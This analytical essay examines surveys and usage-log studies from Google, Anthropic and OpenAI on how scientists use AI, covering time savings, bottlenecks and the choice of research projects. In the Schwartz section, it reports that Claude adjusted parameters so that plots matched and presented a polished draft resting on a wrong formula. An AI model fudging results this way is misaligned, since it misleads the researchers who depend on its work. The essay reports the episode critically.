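In the high case, nearly half of the people who say they save time lose all of it to checking, which is unrealistic. A more reasonable guess is that people who report saving time have about five hours a week left after checking, on average. If the other quarter of respondents save nothing, the average across all respondents is about 3.9 hours a week. It would be lower if the people who save the most time also spend the largest share of it checking.

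It isn't certain that these hours should be subtracted. If respondents had already allowed for checking when they estimated their net savings, as THE Journal's wording suggests, all seven hours remain. But Codreanu describes checking as taking up part of the time scientists save, which fits the subtraction better.

A bigger problem is that the seven hours are the respondents' own estimates. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that even measuring the time wouldn't fully solve this. Lijo reanalysed a randomised study of software developers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that the same 246 tasks support a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on which quantity the analyst estimates. If recorded times from an experiment support estimates this far apart, scientists' recollections must support a considerably wider range.

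Lijo also argues that time saved means little without a count of the errors that get through. A scientist who never checks AI output would report large time savings in Google's survey, but a colleague might later spend some of that time finding the mistakes.

Respondents put most of the saved time back into research. Sina reports that nearly 30% of it goes to producing more research, and about 20% each to running experiments and collecting data, and to harder problems at the frontier of their field. A scientist who saves seven hours would spend roughly two of them producing more research and 1.4 on each of the other two uses.

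More than 80% of respondents thought their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years, and close to 90% expected further growth over the next three. But output often grows as a scientist's career advances or a laboratory hires more people, so not all of this growth is due to AI.

### The backlog of untested hypotheses

Faster work at a computer may not speed up the slowest stage of research, as in the bottleneck arithmetic above. In Google's survey, 24% of respondents said physical experiments and data collection limited research most, which was the most common answer. The share was 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. About 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted towards later stages, such as experiments, over the past two years, and 41% said they had more untested hypotheses than three years ago.

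Sina illustrates the problem with an imaginary research group that comes up with 10 promising candidates a month and can test eight. If AI helps the group come up with 100 a month but test only 10, its backlog grows by 90 candidates every month.

The same example shows a weakness in the survey question. Even before AI, the group leaves two candidates untested each month, so its backlog grows by 72 in three years. Its members could truthfully say that they have more untested hypotheses than three years ago, even if AI had changed nothing. To attribute the growth to AI, we would need to know whether the backlog is growing faster than it used to.

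The downstream shift has a similar problem, because research projects move to later stages over time even without AI. A doctoral student who was designing a study two years ago may now be collecting data for it, and would accurately report that the bottleneck had moved to a later stage. Some of the 44% are probably cases like this. AI may well explain many of the other answers, since it speeds up analysis far more than it speeds up laboratory work, but the survey data don't show how many.

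A longer list of hypotheses may also include weak ones. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not assess the hypotheses' quality, though many seem worth considering. Scientists have always had more ideas than they could test, and most probably forgot the weaker ones. If an AI tool now writes up those weaker ideas as neat proposals, they may stay on the list and make the backlog look worse than it is.

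Respondents do have some time to work through it. According to Sina, researchers in many disciplines already spend nearly eight hours a week on physical experiments and data collection, sometimes more than they spend on data analysis. Adding the 1.4 hours that AI saves them would increase that time by about 18%. This helps if the scientist's own time is the limit, but not if the laboratory is waiting for a microscope or a reagent, or for a crop to grow.

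The bottleneck is worse in some fields than in others. Codreanu told Gamble that researchers in computational fields can propose and test an idea entirely on a computer, although the cost of computing and a shortage of good data can still hold them back. Respondents in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on validation. Checking an AI's prediction of a protein's function, for example, requires experiments in a living system.

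*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise expects formal and theoretical fields to speed up first, but notes that solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, took a large and expensive deployment of AI agents. Mathematics may also have a bottleneck after verification. Sina recounts the mathematician Terence Tao's worry that AI could produce proofs faster than people can understand them and fit them into the rest of mathematics.

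Automated laboratories could ease the physical bottleneck more for some kinds of experiment than for others. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation is still limited to a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

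### Broader fields, safer projects

Most respondents said AI gave them more access to insights from other disciplines. According to Sina, more than 60% said it had broadened research or made it more ambitious. But nearly half said AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky, unexplored ones. Sina describes the safer projects as those with plenty of data, clear standards for judging success, and results that are relatively easy to check.

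These answers are partly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. As Gamble presents the results, the questions about breadth and ambition were about respondents' fields, while the question about safer projects was about their own work. A geneticist might believe that AI is making genetics more ambitious while choosing to do another study of a well-mapped gene. Scientists also know their own projects much better than those of their field, so I expect the answers about safer projects to be more reliable.

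AI could also lead the same scientist to consider a wider variety of ideas but choose less risky projects. For example, it may suggest ten ideas from neighbouring disciplines, and the scientist may then pick the one with the best dataset.

The size of the tilt towards safety is uncertain. If respondents chose between safer, riskier and no change in a single question, those who felt pulled towards safety outnumber the others by at least three to two, and more than a fifth felt no pull either way. If they rated separate statements about safer and riskier work, some may have agreed with both. People also tend to agree with survey statements, which could inflate all of these percentages. Sampling error is a smaller concern, at about four percentage points either way for the full sample.

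The survey also doesn't measure how much each scientist's choice of projects changed. It counts a respondent who dropped a risky ten-year programme the same as one who swapped a routine experiment for a slightly more routine one. A researcher could learn more by asking each scientist to name the last project they started and the best alternative they turned down, then having colleagues rate the risk of both without knowing which was chosen.

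There is still good reason to take the tilt seriously, because AI favours work that scientists can do and check on a computer, as in the earlier example of the two ten-month projects. Sina likens this to the streetlight effect, named after the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. The backlog could increase the tilt, since a laboratory that has 50 untested hypotheses and can test only five has to choose, and the quickest tests are the easiest to justify.

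Codreanu suggested to Gamble that AI could help with this choice by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. The ranking would depend on how these criteria were weighted. Suppose one hypothesis takes a month to test and has a 50% chance of a result worth 1 unit, while another takes six months and has a 10% chance of a result worth 40. A score based on the chance of success favours the first. A score based on expected value per month favours the second, at about 0.67 (0.1 × 40 / 6) against 0.5. A laboratory that used the first kind of score would make the tilt towards safer hypotheses part of its procedures.

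But respondents also say they put about a fifth of the time they save into harder problems. Together with the tilt, this suggests that some scientists use AI to take on more difficult work while others use it to do more of what already works. A problem can also be both hard and safe, as when a team attempts a technically demanding analysis of a well-known dataset.

The questions that scientists consider safe may change as testing gets easier. Sina reports that the US National Science Foundation has given Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory that plans to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years. Researchers will be able to remotely request a protein with a particular function, and AI will design candidates for the laboratory to test. If this works, questions about proteins that are now slow and risky to study could become quick and safe, while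 research on live animals would stay about as slow as it is now. AI might then draw scientists towards proteins for the same reason it now draws them towards existing datasets.

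## Anthropic's study of 207,049 Claude research sessions

Nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey said AI encourages them to choose safer projects, which tend to be ones they can carry out and check on a computer. If AI mainly helps with that kind of work, that should be visible in usage logs. In November 2026, Anthropic published a study, led by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and Lukas Althoff, of how researchers use Claude. It includes usage logs, a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model of how far AI could speed up research.

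Anthropic found that scientists use Claude most for tasks that AI already does well, rather than for those they consider most important for discovery. The logs can't show whether Claude changed anyone's research topic, because they cover only two months and don't show what the same scientists would have studied without it. But they show which kinds of research get the most help from Claude, and scientists may have the most reason to move toward those.

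### The sample and the SciNet taxonomy

The sample has 128,914 sessions from Claude's general interfaces and 78,135 from Claude Code, all between 2 August and 30 September 2026. According to 박's summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, every session came from a consumer plan, and the Claude Code sample includes only sessions in which a person interacted with the agent directly. This excludes runs started by a script, such as a laboratory's nightly job. The study therefore probably misses some of the heaviest users.

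One classifier labels a session as scientific research or not. A second assigns it to a field, a subfield and a single task from SciNet, a task taxonomy that Althoff built with Cristian Alamos. The version in the study has 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks. LLMs wrote the task descriptions, working down from the broad fields in OpenAlex to narrower ones and imitating the style of O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation.

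The SciNet team checked the taxonomy against thousands of papers and against laboratory procedures from protocols.io, a site where scientists share their methods. This is a sensible way to find missing tasks. It is less useful for checking SciNet's estimates of how many hours a year researchers spend on each task, because scientists rarely report in papers and protocols how long the work took, and they leave out most of their false starts.

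박 reports that the classifier chose the right subfield for 74% of the invented test transcripts, compared with 83% for fields and 69% for tasks. Half of the transcripts still contained some of the correct label's wording, which made the test easier. Excluding those transcripts lowers task accuracy to 64%.

That is still good for a choice among thousands of tasks, and many of the errors probably matter little. If the classifier confuses cleaning a dataset with checking it for outliers, the session still counts as data analysis. Anthropic also repeated its analysis on only the roughly 60% of sessions classified with high confidence. The main correlations changed by no more than 0.04, so ambiguous sessions don't seem to explain the results. But this check would miss an error that the classifier makes consistently and with high confidence, such as treating all requests to explain a chart as writing.

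### Which fields use Claude most

Fields with more researchers generally have more Claude sessions. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between a field's share of the world's researchers and its share of sessions is 0.79 for Claude and 0.62 for Claude Code. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation between fields that is associated with their size, about 62% for Claude and 38% for Claude Code.

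Some fields account for a larger share of Claude sessions than of researchers. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of researchers but account for 11.9% of Claude sessions, 2.8 times their share of researchers, and 32.7% of Claude Code sessions, 7.6 times their share. Mathematics, statistics and the social sciences are also overrepresented in Claude sessions. Chemistry and medicine are underrepresented. Medicine has the third-largest share of Claude sessions, at 7.7%, but it has an even larger share of researchers.

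Classification errors can't explain a gap as large as computer science's. Suppose the classifier misplaces 17% of each field's sessions and puts all the misplaced sessions from other fields in computer science. If x is the true share of Claude Code sessions that belong to computer science, then 0.327 = 0.83x + 0.17(1 − x), which makes x about 24%. Even in this extreme case, computer scientists would have more than five times their share of sessions, assuming the classifier is as accurate on real sessions as on invented ones.

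Anthropic assigned sessions by research subject, so a biologist's request to Claude Code for a Python script should count as biology. The gap therefore doesn't come from other scientists writing code.

Much of the gap comes from people who study AI. 박 reports that AI and machine learning researchers make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but account for 5.0% of Claude sessions and 15.2% of Claude Code sessions. If SciNet counts them as computer scientists, they produce nearly half of that field's Claude Code sessions. The remaining computer scientists would still account for 17.5% of Claude Code sessions while making up 3.1% of researchers, a ratio of about 5.6.

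Differences within a field can matter as much as differences between fields. Researchers in computational biology, computational linguistics and computational neuroscience all use Claude heavily, regardless of how much their wider disciplines use it. This fits the idea that Claude mostly helps people who work at a computer. Robotics researchers are also heavy users, even though they work with physical machines, perhaps because they write a lot of code and can test much of it in simulation.

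Use in chemistry and medicine may be low for reasons other than how useful Claude is there. The sample covers only consumer plans, while chemists at drug companies are likely to use company accounts, and hospitals may forbid doctors to put patient data into personal ones. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in China, which has many of the world's chemists, so a comparison with researchers worldwide may understate chemists' interest in Claude.

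### How to read the task ratios

Anthropic grouped SciNet's tasks into eight categories and compared each category's share of sessions with its share of research time. The ratios in the table are the share of sessions divided by the share of research time. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other three rows.

| Category | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Ratio | Share of Claude Code sessions | Ratio |
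|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 1.2 | 48.1% | 1.7 |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 2.0 | 17.6% | 1.1 |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 0.4 | 11.9% | 0.4 |
| The other five, including ideation | 27.8% | 22.8% | 0.8 | 22.4% | 0.8 |

The ratios are only useful for comparing categories, because they would stay the same if everyone used Claude twice as much for everything. Scientists have about five times as many Claude sessions per hour they spend writing as per hour they spend gathering data (2.0 / 0.4). The ratio of 0.4 doesn't mean that they use Claude for 40% of their data gathering.

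Drafting manuscripts is the most common task in both products, accounting for 18.6% of Claude sessions and 11.1% of Claude Code sessions. Scientists make little use of Claude to gather clinical or biochemical data that someone has to collect by hand, but they may use it a lot to collect data online.

Part of the difference between writing and data gathering could come from counting sessions. A scientist may open a new chat for each of a paper's six sections, but ask a single question about a sampling method before three weeks of fieldwork. The writing would then count as six sessions and the fieldwork as one, even if the sampling advice mattered more.

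The ratios also depend on SciNet's estimates of research time, which may be too low for data gathering. By those estimates, a scientist with a 45-hour week has about 16.5 hours left for research after teaching, reviewing and similar work, and spends 4.7 of them gathering data. In Google's survey, researchers in many disciplines reported spending nearly eight hours a week on physical experiments and data collection. If eight of the 16.5 hours went to data gathering, its ratio would fall from 0.4 to about 0.24. Google surveyed different people and may have defined the category more broadly, but the comparison suggests that Anthropic's ratio doesn't understate how much scientists use Claude for gathering data relative to the time they spend on it.

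The large share of sessions involving data analysis matters for what science finds, even if it doesn't affect what scientists study. Two economists can ask the same question of the same dataset and get different answers because they excluded different observations. If both leave that decision to Claude, they may agree more often, including when Claude's choice is poor. In a post about its survey of social scientists, Anthropic warned that AI's "distinctive analytical choices" could shape our collective understanding of the economy and society.

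### The theoretical capability score

Anthropic next asked whether scientists use Claude more for the tasks that AI does better. It needed a measure of ability that didn't depend on use, so it had an LLM judge how well AI could in theory perform the tasks. According to 박, scientists use Claude for the top fifth of tasks two to four times as much as the time they spend on those tasks would predict. If the top fifth took up 15% of research time, for example, it would account for 30% to 60% of sessions. Scientists hardly use Claude for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks.

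We learn little from the bottom of the scale because Claude can't do physical tasks such as pipetting a sample or tagging a bird, so scientists predictably don't ask it to. A more informative test would leave out these tasks and check whether use is still correlated with the score among tasks that scientists do on a computer.

The score may also be less independent of use than it looks. LLMs are trained on text that includes many descriptions of people using LLMs to write code and edit papers, so an LLM's high ratings for those tasks could reflect those descriptions. Heavy use of AI for a task could also lead to better performance on it, since AI companies have a reason to improve their models at whatever their customers ask for most. A stronger test would score the tasks before a new model comes out, then check whether use grows most for the tasks on which the new model improves most.

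Anthropic also estimated how well tasks suit reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward for good results. The method works best when a computer can check the result quickly, as with code that must pass a test. It is less suited to choosing a research question, because it may take ten years to learn whether the question was good, and experts may disagree even then.

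If AI companies keep relying on reinforcement learning, their models will probably improve fastest at work that is easy to check. The safer projects in Google's survey were also relatively easy to check, so scientists could be drawn to them even more as models improve. However, better models may also learn to do things that nobody can currently check automatically.

### What researchers consider important

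Researchers in the survey ranked ideation and data gathering above data analysis in importance to research results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Yet they use Claude relatively little for ideation or data gathering. The obvious explanation for data gathering is that much of the work is physical.

The low use of Claude for ideation is harder to explain, since a scientist can do it entirely in a chat window. Claude may not be good enough at it, or scientists may prefer to do it themselves, as the surveys described earlier suggest. They may also need less of it, since a biologist might need a hundred charts to answer the one good question they need in a year.

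The study probably also undercounts ideation, because its classifier gives each session only one task. If an economist asks Claude for a research question and then spends two hours in the same session analysing data, the session will probably count as data analysis, even though the first five minutes determined the topic.

A category's share of sessions is a poor measure of its influence on research direction. One percent of the sample is about 2,000 sessions. If Claude persuaded scientists to start a new project in even a tenth of them, those 200 sessions would change what scientists study more than all the sessions spent drafting manuscripts. The logs don't show whether this happened, but Anthropic could find out by asking users who had an ideation session what they were working on six months later.

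### The acceleration scenarios

In Anthropic's economic model, current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science. If AI automated every non-physical step, output in those fields would rise to as much as 15 or 16 times its current level. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry (Radar Digital, *Anthropic*, 2026).

박 points out that Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts, although Radar Digital calls them estimates. No one has observed the doubling, because usage logs don't measure output.

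A model like this has to assume how long each task takes, how much AI speeds it up, and how the tasks combine into finished research. The bottleneck formula from the first section is the simplest version, and it shows how demanding the scenarios are. To double output, AI would have to make three-quarters of the work three times faster, or 56% of it ten times faster. To multiply output by 16, it would have to leave people with only a sixteenth of the work, so a project that now takes 40 hours of research would take two and a half hours.

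Even a little checking would greatly reduce the larger figure. If scientists spent 5% of the original project time verifying AI's output, the gain would fall from 16 times to about 9, or 1 / (0.0625 + 0.05). At 10%, it would fall to about 6. A gain of 15 or 16 times is therefore possible only if AI also does nearly all of the checking or scientists accept unchecked results. Mathematicians can sometimes use software to verify every step of a proof, but statisticians have no such software for checking whether a survey question measured the right thing.

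In fields that collect data by hand, the physical work limits how much AI can raise output. Data gathering takes 28.6% of research time across all fields. If all of it were physical and AI did everything else instantly, output could rise to at most 3.5 times its current level (1 / 0.286). If only half of it were physical, the limit would be about 7 times.

The assumption about how tasks combine can matter just as much. The bottleneck formula assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each task. But scientists can sometimes do more of one task and less of another, for instance by running more analyses on an old dataset instead of collecting a new one. Economists often represent this with a formula such as

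output = A^0.5 × G^0.5

where A is the amount of analysis and G is the amount of data gathering. Suppose each takes half of a scientist's time, and AI makes analysis ten times faster. With fixed amounts of each task, output rises by a factor of about 1.8. With this formula, it rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

The extra gain comes from doing a different kind of research, with ten times as much analysis of the same amount of data. How much AI speeds up science may therefore depend partly on how willing scientists are to change what they do. A model that allows a lot of substitution will predict faster progress, but some of that progress will be reanalysis of existing data.

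Uneven gains could also change the mix of research even if no scientist changed topic. Suppose every researcher now produces the same amount, so computer scientists produce 4.3% of all research. If their output rose 16 times and nobody else's changed, their share would grow to about 42%. If everyone else's output also doubled, their share would be 26%. At current capability, with computer science output doubled and the rest unchanged, their share would be only about 8%. These figures are rough, because research output also depends on whether anyone funds, reviews and reads it.

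Reviewing alone could prevent such growth. If output rose 16-fold and each paper still needed two reviewers, a researcher who now spends an hour a week on reviews would need to spend 16 hours, unless AI took over the reviewing too. The scenarios are most useful for comparing fields. I put little weight on the exact multiples, but it is very plausible that statistics will gain more than field ecology.

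### Schwartz's "Claude-shaped" problems

Two posts on Anthropic's website by Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, show how a tool can influence the choice of problems. The first, *Vibe physics*, describes how he supervised Claude through a particle physics calculation using only text prompts. Physicists use a number called the C-parameter to describe the shape of the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. The standard approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and the goal was to correct the prediction there.

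Schwartz chose this problem himself, with Claude's limits in mind. He usually gives second-year graduate students well-defined projects that are almost sure to work, and leaves open-ended ones to more advanced students. He gave Claude a second-year project that he was confident he could do himself, so that he could check every step.

Claude produced a professional-looking draft within days, but it had adjusted parameters to make the plots match. The central formula was also wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first, and he took hours to confirm that the formula was the problem. Claude corrected it once he explained what was wrong.

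Schwartz might never have found the error if the problem had been unfamiliar to him. Scientists who have to check everything an AI tool produces have good reason to stick to problems they already know how to solve, which may be part of why Google's respondents felt drawn towards safer projects. Schwartz used Claude Opus 4.5, which is now about a year old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so this reason may be getting weaker.

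Schwartz chose a suitable problem, and he says the paper took two weeks instead of the usual year. That would be about 26 times faster, compared with the doubling in Anthropic's scenario for current AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because his is one physicist's estimate for a single project and Anthropic's covers whole fields. But a scientist who gains that much on one type of problem, and much less on others, will be tempted to look for more of the first type.

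The second post, Schwartz's *Claude-shaped science* (2026), describes how he "stopped fighting Claude" and let it find problems suited to the current generation of LLMs. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations in quantitative science. Similar calculations appear in very different areas of science, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields.

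The connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. Claude could identify problems it was able to solve, but Schwartz needed experts in those fields to judge which were worth solving, and he worked with them to steer BootLoops towards questions they cared about. A scientist without such collaborators might have published the unremarkable results, and a reader who saw only that the mathematics was right might not have noticed that they were unremarkable.

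This is the clearest example in Anthropic's material of AI changing what a scientist works on, because Schwartz says he let the tool guide the choice. But it is only one case, from a scientist who has worked with machine learning for a decade, and Anthropic chose to publish his account. Schwartz also acknowledges that many academic scientists who try AI in their own work feel that their experience doesn't match the excitement.

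It also complicates the question of whether AI narrows science. A particle physicist who starts working on ecology and population genetics has broadened his range of topics, but he brings the same methods to each of them. If many scientists did the same, research could cover more topics with fewer methods. An analysis that maps papers by topic would show the increase in topics but could easily miss the decline in methods.

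## OpenAI's study of 1,819 academic scientists

Schwartz let Claude lead him to new problems, but one physicist's account can't show how common this is. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, provides broader evidence on how scientists and an LLM divide the work of finding ideas. Liao and colleagues classified 580,186 messages from 1,819 academic scientists. For messages about research ideas, they recorded what the scientist supplied and what the scientist wanted from ChatGPT. They also surveyed 251 of the scientists.

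About two-thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT to find or develop ideas, though they usually brought a question or idea of their own. ChatGPT therefore has many chances to influence what they study, but it is harder to tell whether it does, because the team didn't follow the ideas beyond the chat.

### From advanced messages to verified academics

OpenAI had published a much cruder count in January, in *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026). The company took a random sample of anonymised conversations from 2025 and picked out "advanced" messages in the hard sciences and mathematics, meaning research-oriented messages that needed at least graduate-level expertise to answer. It estimated that these messages grew by 47% during the year, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million a week, and that about 1.3 million people a week were sending them.

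That definition picks out people who send difficult messages, whether or not they are scientists. A master's student who wanted help with a thesis could count, but a professor who asked to shorten an abstract might not, because that takes no graduate training. OpenAI also reported that these users sent coding messages nearly 12 times as often as typical users. That gap is partly to be expected, since asking for help with research code is one way to be counted in the group. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), writing and communication was the most common use in the January report, and analysis and calculation was the least common.

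The November study selected people rather than messages, and all of them belonged to ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a free plan that OpenAI announced in July for researchers at selected institutions. Their messages date from 20 August to 22 September 2026 and include requests to Codex. The scientists sent an average of about 319 messages each, or 66 a week, compared with roughly 6.5 a week per user in the January count (8.4 / 1.3). Part of that gap exists because the January count left out routine requests.

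Critics quoted by 许 point out that the participants were all interested in using AI. The survey respondents, only about 14% of the 1,819, selected themselves twice, by applying for the plan and then by agreeing to answer questions about AI. Comparisons within the sample, such as between coding and administration, should be more reliable than conclusions about scientists in general.

The five weeks may also be unusual. They fall around the start of the academic year in many countries, when scientists have lectures to prepare. The plan was only a few weeks old, so some members were probably still trying it out.

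OpenAI has a stake in the results. Shan and Chatterji work for the company, and Liao, of the University of California, Berkeley, is a paid OpenAI contractor. OpenAI's *Science* news page lists the study on 16 November, the same day as an expansion of the free plan to 200,000 researchers.

### Activities, fields and ages

Reading and learning accounted for 27.7% of the average scientist's scientific messages, and writing and communication for another 26.9%, according to EconoTimes. Other scientific uses made up the remaining 45%.

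Requests classified as reading may also affect research direction. For example, a biologist might ask ChatGPT for the most important papers on cell ageing, read only the five it names, and later think of a research question that those papers raise. The classifier would count the request as reading, even though it helped determine the question.

Requests for ChatGPT to carry out a piece of research from start to finish made up only 0.4% of messages, or about one message for a scientist who sent 319. This share understates how much research the agents did, because a single request can start hours of work by a coding agent, while understanding a difficult paper may take 20 short questions. Still, OpenAI would presumably have preferred to report a larger number, which makes this one easier to believe.

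Liao and colleagues compared seven fields: biology, chemistry and materials science, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, and physics. Their comparison leaves out the social sciences, which were overrepresented among Claude's users, and has no separate category for medicine.

智东西 reports that 31% of respondents in mathematics and statistics thought AI would cut OpenAI's hypothetical ten-year discovery to three years or less, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. That order makes sense because mathematicians rarely have to wait for someone to build a prototype. But if the 250 respondents were spread evenly over seven fields, each field would have only about 36. The gap between mathematics and engineering is probably real, but the three-point gap between mathematics and computer science is too small to interpret.

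The team also compared scientists aged 18 to 29, 30 to 39, and 40 and over, because experience and responsibilities may affect how people use AI. Age is only a rough guide to either. Many scientists in their twenties are doctoral students who write their own code, while a 50-year-old who runs a laboratory may leave the coding to students. If older scientists ask ChatGPT for less code, the reason may be their job more than their attitude to AI.

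The same difference in jobs matters for generating ideas. A student who gets an idea from ChatGPT may need a supervisor's permission to pursue it, but the head of a laboratory can assign five people to work on it.

### Who supplies the idea

Liao and colleagues report that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, which covers exploring possible directions and forming specific questions. They counted scientists who sent at least three such messages in the five weeks.

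Three messages is under 1% of what the average scientist sent. The 68% figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that scientists use Claude relatively little for ideation, because most scientists can use AI for ideation occasionally without it making up much of their total use.

Such a low threshold also makes the figure sensitive to small errors, and according to the paper, nobody could check the labels by hand. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 1% of messages that aren't about ideas as ideation. If the errors were independent, a scientist who sent 319 such messages would have a 62% chance of getting at least three false labels, compared with about 1% for someone who sent 50. Some of the heavy users among the 68% may therefore have been counted by mistake.

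On the other hand, many scientists choose a new project only every year or two. Some who would ask ChatGPT for help with that choice had no reason to during these five weeks, so the share who ever use it for ideation could be higher than 68%.

The table gives the split of ideation messages, as 智东西 reports it.

| What the scientist does | Share of ideation messages |
|---|---|
| Supplies a specific question and asks for help with it | 35% |
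| Supplies an idea and asks ChatGPT to improve it | 36% |
| Asks ChatGPT to propose a research question | 23% |
| Unclassified | 6% |

An invented exchange of each type shows how differently they can affect research.

A geophysicist asks ChatGPT whether ten years of monthly readings are enough to tell if small earthquakes near a reservoir follow changes in its water level. According to ChatGPT, heavy rain could both fill the reservoir and raise the water pressure in the rock below, so the readings alone won't show whether the reservoir or the rain is the cause. The geophysicist then either adds rainfall data and continues, or drops the question as too difficult.

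A chemist suspects that humidity ruins a promising battery material and asks ChatGPT to sharpen the idea. It suggests leaving samples at five humidity levels for a day and measuring how well each conducts lithium ions. The topic is the same, but the experiment will now show how much humidity matters and may not explain why.

A marine ecologist has surveyed seagrass in 40 bays for ten years and asks ChatGPT what else she could study with the data. It suggests testing whether seagrass recovers more slowly from heatwaves in bays with heavy boat traffic. She had planned to study fish next, but she studies this question instead because it needs no new fieldwork.

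Only the ecologist moves to a topic that ChatGPT proposed. But ChatGPT might have ended the geophysicist's project, which would also change what science gets done. Scientists who ask ChatGPT to evaluate an idea probably believe, correctly, that they still decide whether to pursue it, but a discouraging answer can lead them to drop it.

Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they are exploring research directions. When they develop a specific question, they typically supply the question or idea themselves and ask ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. ChatGPT's proposals are therefore most common at the stage where a suggestion could most change what a scientist studies. A scientist could take a direction from ChatGPT, later write their own question within it, and appear in the later messages as the source of the idea.

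For the same reason, the 23% may understate how many ideas begin with ChatGPT. A request to improve an idea may concern one that ChatGPT proposed a minute earlier. If scientists followed every request for a proposal with one request to improve the result, 46% of ideation messages would concern ideas that began with ChatGPT. The 23% could also overstate ChatGPT's influence, because a scientist can easily ask for ten ideas and use none of them.

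### Follow-up requests and checking

According to EconoTimes, the average scientist followed up on 31.8% of their requests. It says the team counted a follow-up if the scientist's next message about a scientific task, in the same conversation and within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision.

The rate was highest for writing, at 38%, and was 34% both for research software and for analysing evidence and theory. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT writes worse than it programs, because a scientist can tell immediately that a paragraph sounds wrong but may find an error in an analysis only when trying to reproduce it a month later.

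Follow-ups are therefore a poor measure of how carefully scientists check ChatGPT's answers. A physicist might work through ChatGPT's derivation on paper and find it correct, paste it into a manuscript unread, or see that it is nonsense and give up. In all three cases, the physicist has no reason to send a follow-up.

Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed more expertise. They may take more care with difficult work, or ChatGPT may get more of it wrong. Either way, the finding suggests that expert knowledge still matters when scientists hand a task to AI, as it did when Schwartz found the mistake in Claude's formula.

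Respondents most often named the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty with the tool (45.4%). Codreanu and colleagues also found substantial demand for verification among Google's respondents. When the OpenAI team asked respondents to choose up to three limits on research in general, 51.8% chose time or staffing, 43.8% chose funding, and 25.5% chose difficulty validating or reproducing results. ChatGPT could ease the shortage of time but not the lack of funding.

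### The self-estimated speed-ups

EconoTimes reports that respondents estimated they would need 1.9 times as long to do equally good work without AI, on average across eight kinds of research activity. The estimates ranged from 1.35 times as long for research administration to 2.83 for software and code, with ideation at about 2. These ratios correspond to time savings of 26% for administration, about 50% for ideation and 65% for code.

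Averaging the speed-ups for different activities can overstate the overall speed-up. Suppose a scientist would spend ten hours on code and ten on administration without AI. With AI, the code takes 3.5 hours and the administration 7.4, so 20 hours of work shrinks to 10.9, a speed-up of 1.83. The simple average of the two activities' speed-ups, 2.83 and 1.35, is 2.09. That average would be correct only if the scientist spent equal time on the two activities with AI.

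The wording of the question probably raises the estimates too. An economist might have made three charts for a paper before AI, but makes ten with ChatGPT because each takes only a few minutes. When asked how long the same work would take without AI, the economist has to estimate the time for making all ten by hand, rather than the three they would have made. The answer can be accurate and still exaggerate how much sooner the paper was finished.

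The estimates also look high compared with Google's. For a scientist who does 16.5 hours of research a week, as in the earlier example based on SciNet, a ratio of 1.9 would mean saving about 15 hours, more than twice the 6.9 hours reported by the scientists in Google's survey who saved time. Glynn's doubts about such estimates apply especially to respondents who had applied for an AI tool. The ranking of activities is more believable than the ratios, because it fits other studies' findings about coding and because a general liking for AI should raise the estimates for every activity.

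### Faster work or better questions

Nearly all respondents (98%) expected AI to speed up discovery. About 22% thought it would cut the hypothetical ten-year discovery to three years or less, and 50% expected the discovery to take four to seven years.

If every part of a ten-year project became 1.9 times faster, the project would take about 5.3 years, which is close to the middle of the most popular range. Many respondents may have assumed that the speed-up on their own tasks would carry over to the whole discovery. By the bottleneck arithmetic, the full speed-up wouldn't carry over in a field that depends on slow experiments, unless AI speeds those up too. But respondents may also have expected AI to improve greatly over the decade, in which case their forecasts could be too cautious.

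The scientists' reasons are more informative about research direction than their forecasts. The team identified 367 reasons in 224 written answers. 智东西 reports that 52% of the reasons were about finishing research tasks faster, 23% about finding more promising questions, and 14% about exploring a wider range of questions.

Speed is the most common reason, but the other two, better questions and broader questions, together make up 37%, or about 135 reasons. If each reason fits one category and nobody gave the same reason twice, between 84 and 135 people gave at least one of these two, or 38% to 60% of those who wrote an answer. So a large minority of these scientists, and possibly a majority, expect AI to help by changing what they or their colleagues study.

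AI could help scientists choose better questions while narrowing the range of questions they study. If ChatGPT correctly identified the most promising question in a field and suggested it to every scientist, each would have a better question, but they would collectively study a narrower range.

### From ChatGPT's suggestions to published papers

In response to this study, Bik warned that AI-assisted ideas could cluster around popular topics. That risk depends on how varied the AI's suggestions are. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generate a wider range of ideas than other LLMs.

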